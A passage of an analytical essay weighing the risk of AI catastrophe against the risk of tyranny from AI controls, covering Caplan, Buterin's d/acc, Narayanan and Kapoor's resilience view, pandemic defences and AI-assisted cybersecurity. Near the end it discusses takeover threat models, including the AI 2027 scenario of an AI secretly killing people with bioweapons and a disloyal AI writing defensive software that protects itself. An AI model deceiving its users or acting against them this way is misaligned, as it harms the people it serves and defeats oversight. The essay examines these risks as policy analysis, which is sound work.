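In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Douglas Farrow rejects the choice between Armageddon and the Antichrist, arguing that in the Bible the Antichrist brings about Armageddon. In secular terms, a tyranny could cause the catastrophe it promised to prevent, which is close to what Thiel told the Hoover Institution. Farrow also wants restraint to apply to anyone who lusts for power, including technology companies that collect vast amounts of data.

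Thiel's most practical suggestion is that people who do not believe in free trade should negotiate trade treaties, because they will fight over the details. Governments could apply this to AI by putting someone who distrusts global control on every team that negotiates AI controls.

### A tyranny with nothing outside it

The economist Bryan Caplan expressed a similar fear without relying on theology in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last. Armies defeated some of them. Others softened after a leader died, because successors such as Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping did not want to continue as before. The prosperity of freer countries also undermined the official story.

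A world government would have no other countries to be compared with and no foreign armies to face. Technology might solve the problem of succession, for example by extending a dictator's life or helping the regime detect disloyal people before they rise to power. Caplan guesses there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if only one remains.

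Caplan says these are personal guesses, but the 250-fold gap shows how much weight he puts on having places outside a single government's control. Bostrom partly agrees, granting that a world government would be a single point of failure, because a regime captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal something better.

Others think a world authority would itself be the greatest danger. It would need powerful AI and weapons to keep control, and might search for more dangerous technologies while forbidding them to everyone else. Even without a foreign enemy, governments have killed enormous numbers of their own people. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, which resulted from state policy, killed perhaps 30 million. A world authority would also have reasons to arm against rebels, although a defender of world government could answer that most arms races start between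 rival states and that it would have no rivals.

Caplan's numbers are a strong argument against merging countries but a weaker one against treaties, because a nuclear inspectorate or an agreement on AI limits leaves about 200 governments in place. But having many countries would protect people less if they all adopted the same monitoring system, or if two powers could switch off everyone else's computers.

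### The race concentrates power too

Rejecting controls does not keep power dispersed either. Alexander's essay argues that if AI does not escape human control, the current race will by default end with one company winning. That company might build a superintelligence that can overpower everyone else, or it might win in a more ordinary way, as Google won search, but collect the income that now goes to human workers, about half of the world's income. Its government would almost certainly get involved. The two might merge their interests, the government might seize the company, or the company might overthrow the government, and ordinary people would have little say in any of these outcomes.

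Several companies are still within months of one another, and developers of open-weight models are perhaps 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. But Alexander notes that recent open-weight models cost over $100 million to train, and asks who will give models away if training one costs $10 billion in 2030. AI that speeds up AI research could also turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one.

Comparing the two dangers requires four estimates. Let a₀ and a₁ be the chances of an AI catastrophe without controls and with them, and t₀ and t₁ the chances of a lasting tyranny. If both outcomes are about equally bad, controls are worthwhile when:

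a₀ − a₁ > t₁ − t₀

Suppose controls cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. If they raise the risk of tyranny from 2 per cent to 5 per cent, the total falls from 12 to 9. If they raise the risk of tyranny to 10 per cent, the total rises to 14. Supporters of controls often ignore the added risk of tyranny, which is thedavidsj's main complaint. Opponents often assume there is no risk of tyranny without controls, which is Alexander's main complaint. A badly designed control could easily raise the total risk, while one that also spread power could reduce both risks. thedavidsj adds that a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction, in which case the risk of tyranny would count for more than the risk of catastrophe.

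### Warning signs

Nobody can measure t directly, but the design of a control gives some early evidence. Four features deserve particular suspicion.

| Sign | Bounded control | Entrenching control |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions | The limit also binds those who enforce it | The army, the police or favoured companies escape it |
| Secrecy | Some methods are secret; rules and totals are public | The rules themselves are secret |
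| Removable overseers | Someone else appoints and dismisses them | The power-holder can dismiss them |
| No exit | The public can change the rules or the controllers | Change needs the controllers' consent |

Secrecy or an exemption alone is weak evidence that power is becoming centralised. Inspectors may need to hide how they caught a smuggler, and a laboratory that develops vaccines may need an exemption. Secret rules are much worse than secret methods. Even people who had read Section 215 carefully could not know that the surveillance court had secretly interpreted it to allow the bulk collection of phone records.

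The independence of overseers is worth checking before anyone needs to rely on it. Even many boards and auditors offer little protection if the president or the agency's director can dismiss them all, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board showed. The June 2026 order against Anthropic had two of the four signs, secrecy and the lack of an independent overseer, but negotiation ended it after 18 days.

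Exit is the hardest feature to get right, because a limit that anyone can leave will not contain a catastrophic technology. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. People need a way to replace the controllers and rewrite the rules, but individual laboratories and states should not be able to leave whenever they like. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies a similar test to authority handed to AI systems, under which delegation is not a permanent loss of control while people keep effective decision rights, a replacement for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Britain's identity cards passed that test. They were introduced for three purposes and came to have 39 users, but the courts could criticise them publicly, Parliament could abolish them, and the country could run well without them.

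## Could stronger defences replace restrictions?

An air filter protects everyone in a room, and a government would struggle to use it to control people. If enough defences like this made attacks fail, people could leave access to powerful tools largely open and would need fewer inspectors, keyholders and emergency powers. Vitalik Buterin argues for building such defences quickly, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for a similar approach, which they call resilience.

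### Defensive acceleration

Buterin calls his approach d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He argues that people should speed up technologies that protect more easily than they harm, and prefer ones that do not give power to a central authority. In 2024 he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he saw an 8 or 9 per cent chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as human extinction. He also took seriously the fear that AI would produce a totalitarian world government, and d/acc is meant to reduce both dangers.

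| Domain | Attack | Defences Buterin favours |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | An engineered pandemic | Air filters, sewage monitoring, quick tests, vaccines that any modern clinic can make |
| Physical | Bombardment or loss of supplies | Fortifications, solar panels and batteries, satellite internet |
| Cyber | Hacking | Mathematical proofs that code is secure, barriers between programs |
| Information | Deception and manipulation | Crowd-sourced fact-checks, prediction markets, AI assistants loyal to their users |

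*d/acc* defends each part of the idea by describing what happens without it. If people spread powerful tools widely but neglect defence, they may avoid rule by a single group, but catastrophe is a constant risk, and somebody may offer protection and then stay in charge permanently. If they build defences but centralise them, the central authority can cause the disaster or misjudge it. Buterin's example is covid. He says it may have come from research that major governments funded, and that the World Health Organization took years to recognise it as airborne. If people try to stop technology from advancing, they lose its benefits, and whoever cheats most gets ahead. He accepts that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far, but doesn't think such restraint can last forever.

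The covid example only partly supports Buterin. The origin of the virus is still disputed, and central governments with very large budgets paid for much of the vaccine effort. Some of his defences also pass only one of his two tests. Starlink, an example from Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, is a satellite network that keeps working when someone cuts the cables on the ground, but a single company controls it.

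A defence can make an attack more tempting. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country with a good shield might strike first and expect to survive the weakened retaliation. Air filters carry no such risk, but a program that finds security flaws helps attackers if they run it before defenders do.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin argues that more of the defence has to come from making the world less vulnerable, because a powerful AI could take over a surveillance system and use it to attack. He sums up his preference as "armor the sheep" instead of "hunt down all the wolves". He is answering people who read Bostrom's hypothesis as proof that only a dominant power with universal surveillance can keep everyone safe.

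### Resilience or non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, whose effects took decades to unfold. The essay opposes non-proliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can have powerful models. According to Velikov's summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, its main reasons are that non-proliferation creates single points of failure and concentrates power. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists the four kinds of resilience that the essay recommends instead:

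- protecting democratic institutions and civil society;
- building the technical and policy skills that good defences require;
- taking steps that help however AI develops;
- taking steps that assume AI stays under human control.

Their main later statement on risk was a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) agreed that AI's effect on jobs looked normal so far, but thought its dangers justified extraordinary regulation, partly because even developers can't predict which abilities will emerge.

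In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Export controls on chips are modest by this standard, but Kapoor and Narayanan expect non-proliferation measures to escalate. AI has no bottleneck like uranium, because the methods for building it are well known. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to license each release and restrict open-weight models, and then do the same for the next technology.

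Critics of restrictions point out that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. The critics also cite "fuzzers", programs that feed software unexpected inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and for years fuzzers have found flaws faster than any person. They helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had deeper access to their own systems.

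These precedents are encouraging, but they come from harms that people could repair. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that early internet worms completely upset the balance for a while, and that 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites. Society could learn from those attacks, but might not get that chance with a catastrophic technology. Other critics dispute the word "normal". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that the pair are probably closer to right about jobs in 2035, but thinks AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

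Their biological proposals are also more restrictive than the word "resilience" suggests. They would have companies screen DNA orders and authorities track dangerous materials, which limits access to materials instead of AI models. Restricting materials is probably better, because a pathogen has to be made from something physical, but someone still has to enforce the restrictions.

### A pathogen that dies out

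Biology offers the clearest example of a defence that needs no surveillance. A pathogen's reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. Suppose R is 3, air filters halve transmission, and masks and isolation prevent 40 per cent of what remains:

R = 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

If defences keep the average number of people each case infects below 1, each generation of cases is smaller than the last. At an average of 0.9, a thousand cases lead to 900, then 810, and the outbreak ends after about 10,000 in all. With no defences and an average of 3, the same thousand would lead to 243,000 new cases in the fifth generation. These defences work without anyone tracing contacts or monitoring laboratories.

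Buterin imagines such an outbreak in 2042, when filters already clean most indoor air. People carry pocket testers that detect the new virus, and about 60 per cent of them wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. The pandemic disappears in two months.

The margin in the calculation is thin, as small changes show.

| Assumption | R | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.90 | Shrinks |
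| Filters prevent 40 per cent of transmission, not 50 | 1.08 | Grows |
| Masks and isolation prevent 30 per cent of the rest, not 40 | 1.05 | Grows |
| One infection in three happens at home, where neither measure helps | 1.60 | Grows |
| The pathogen starts with an R of 6 | 1.80 | Grows |

An outbreak also shrinks slowly at an R of 0.9. If each generation of infections takes five days, an outbreak with 1,000 cases per generation needs about 11 months to fall below one case per generation. To do so in two months, as in Buterin's story, R would have to be about 0.56.

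He thinks better technology could do much more. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says this would stop even measles. Measles usually has an R of 12 to 18 in a population with no immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would bring it to 1 or below, but a 10-fold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8. The factors are his rough guesses, so vaccination would still be needed as a backstop.

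### No defence, or one that comes too late

Filters, unlike vaccines, work before anyone knows there has been an attack. Scientists designed a covid vaccine within days, as Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* notes, but regulators in Britain and America approved the first ones only in December 2020, about 11 months later. A pathogen with an R of 3 and a five-day generation time could go from one case to more than a billion in about three months if nobody changed their behaviour, so the defences already installed would matter most against it.

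Some threats have no good defence yet. Buterin concedes that his biological measures do not cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized killer drones. He argues that neither would allow a sudden, total victory and that it is easier to see how to defend against them, but he gives little support for this. Indoor air filters would catch some mirror bacteria but do nothing for crops or wild animals. Nuclear weapons are a much older example, since no country can reliably stop a large missile attack. Preventing one still depends mainly on deterrence and arms control.

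Defence can also require the surveillance it was supposed to replace. The Foresight Institute, which fears world government at least as much as Buterin does, proposes "active shields", networks of sensors and machines that detect an attack and stop it. To tell dangerous biotechnology from harmless work, the sensors would have to watch small laboratories at the scale of molecules. The institute says this suggests "almost unimaginable surveillance levels". It proposes encrypting the data and having rival parts of the network monitor one another. That might prevent one centre from controlling everything, but people would still be closely watched.

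### Attack and defence in 2026

AI has tested these ideas in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

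Fixing the flaws was much harder than finding them. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. It had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

Only about 10 per cent of 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer by September, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. At that pace, reporting the rest would take nearly four more years. But the backlog is less alarming than its size suggests, because maintainers rated only 51 per cent of the flaws as serious, compared with 92 per cent in Claude's ratings. Garrity, whose employer sells data on software flaws, also found 202 fixes listed in Anthropic's ledger but 421 on its dashboard.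 In June, Schneier (2026) had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company refused to release details.

Major organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious security flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos (Emberson, 2026, *Disclosed CVEs*).

Attackers are benefiting from AI too. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports, citing Britain's AI Security Institute, that the length of cyber operations AI can reliably carry out alone doubles about every five months, a more than fivefold increase each year. It also reports that Google disrupted the first attack campaign to use a previously unknown flaw that AI had weaponised. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation.

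Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks attackers currently benefit more from AI than defenders do. Martin (2026) explains why in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attack gives a clear signal when it works, and automated systems are good at learning from such signals and acting on them. A defender often can't tell whether a measure has succeeded, and a bad patch can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each step. Yet Martin reported in late September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, while nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

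Attackers can probably make fuller use of AI than defenders today, but the measurable increase so far is mostly in finding and fixing flaws. This could change quickly, because each published patch shows attackers where to look. Many companies then take weeks or months to install it, according to Alspach (2026) in *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*.

Glasswing also complicates the argument for open access, because defenders had a head start only while Anthropic withheld the model from almost everyone else. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such restrictions may help in the short run. However, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that it is difficult to block harmful uses of AI in hacking without also slowing defensive work.

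The evidence in biology is much thinner. barnoldlaw (2026) quotes the same international report as saying that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show that AI has made attacks more common. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and each of these gives defenders a chance to intervene. If AI helped attackers obtain these too, defenders would be in a worse position than in cybersecurity, because a developer can copy a software patch at almost no cost, while a health service has to vaccinate people one by one.

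### Who pays for the defence?

Many defences mainly help people other than the buyer. Suppose, for illustration, that filtering the air costs an employer $100 per worker each year, saves the employer $60 in sick leave, and saves everyone else $200. Society would gain $160 per worker, but the employer would lose $40, so it doesn't buy the filters. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) makes the general point that safety and security are often public goods, which markets undersupply, and adds that Buterin does not really specify how to change the market.

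Buterin's later answer relies partly on new ways to fund such goods. In quadratic funding, a donor's money goes further when many other people support the same project. The ideal total for a project is:

Funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the individual gifts. A hundred people who give $1 each direct $10,000 to a project, with a matching fund paying the other $9,900, while one person who gives $100 directs only $100. Buterin acknowledges that this can become a popularity contest that overlooks obscure but vital software. In his newer "deep funding", jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and competing AI models estimate the rest. Under either method, somebody still has to fill the matching fund. Holding owners liable when their equipment is hacked would push companies to pay for their own security, but not for a volunteer's.

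Governments could pay for stronger defences. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments have been slow to do so because resilience needs new laws, budgets and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict an AI company. Restrictions are also "morally satisfying", since the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. This explanation is convincing, but it weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience. If the American government is too disorganised to fund security for hospitals and power grids, those defences may not arrive in time.

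### When the attacker is the AI

Stronger defences would be tested most severely if an AI system turned against the people who use it. In one version of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, an AI called Consensus-1 quietly infects almost everyone with biological weapons and then kills them in 2030. Buterin replies that if technology has advanced that far, defences will have advanced too. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings.

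He names three conditions for this to work. Consensus-1 must not control everyone's local security forces, must not be able to hack every country's defences at once, and must not dominate what people read and hear. On hacking, he expects defence to win eventually, because developers will use AI to remove flaws before they release any code. His evidence for this is a chart of bug rates from a survey by an AI research tool, which is weak support for such an important claim. To counter manipulation, he wants everybody to have an AI assistant that runs on their own device and is loyal to them.

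In his reply, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo challenges Buterin to write out a scenario in which people hold off misaligned AI systems that have already won the trust of business and political leaders. He predicts that Buterin would get stuck when he had to explain who builds the loyal assistants. This is a serious difficulty, because if developers use a disloyal AI to write the defensive software, the software may protect the AI instead of its users.

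An attacker can also look for the weakest defence. If defences block each of five independent methods 90 per cent of the time, an attacker that tries all five has a 41 per cent chance of getting through, and a superintelligent one might find a sixth method. Buterin argues that a good chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position and had a lot to lose, though he does not claim that people would win cleanly. But an AI that expected its developer to replace it soon would have less reason to wait.

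His other answer is to prevent any one system from getting far ahead of the others, since he thinks defence is unrealistic mainly when one does. He therefore regards hostility to open-weight models as risky. But wider access also helps human attackers, and he doesn't go as far as saying that people should speed up the most advanced AI as long as they publish it.

### Buying time for defences

Buterin says the best objection to his original 2023 essay came from people who worry about AI safety. They argued that society could build all these defences if it had half a century to prepare, but that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, people also have to slow the dangerous work. He accepted this in January 2025 and therefore added liability and the soft pause to his proposals. In July he wrote that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years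 than in three, and less risky still in 30. He thinks the most robust way to slow its development is probably a treaty that covers the most advanced hardware and does not exempt armed forces.

Such a limit would gain only about five years if laptops catch up with today's supercomputers as fast as he expects. For that to happen, the computing power needed would have to fall 100,000-fold, or tenfold every year, from a cluster of 10,000 AI chips to a laptop with a tenth of one chip's power. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell even faster for a time, though the cost of training a new model may not fall as quickly.

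The value of a delay therefore depends on how fast defenders can use it. In two years, software maintainers could repair a great deal of code if governments or companies paid them. Rebuilding the ventilation in most of the world's buildings would take longer, although portable filters could protect many hospitals, schools and care homes in the meantime. A government that imposed a pause but funded none of this work would face much the same attacks when the pause ended.
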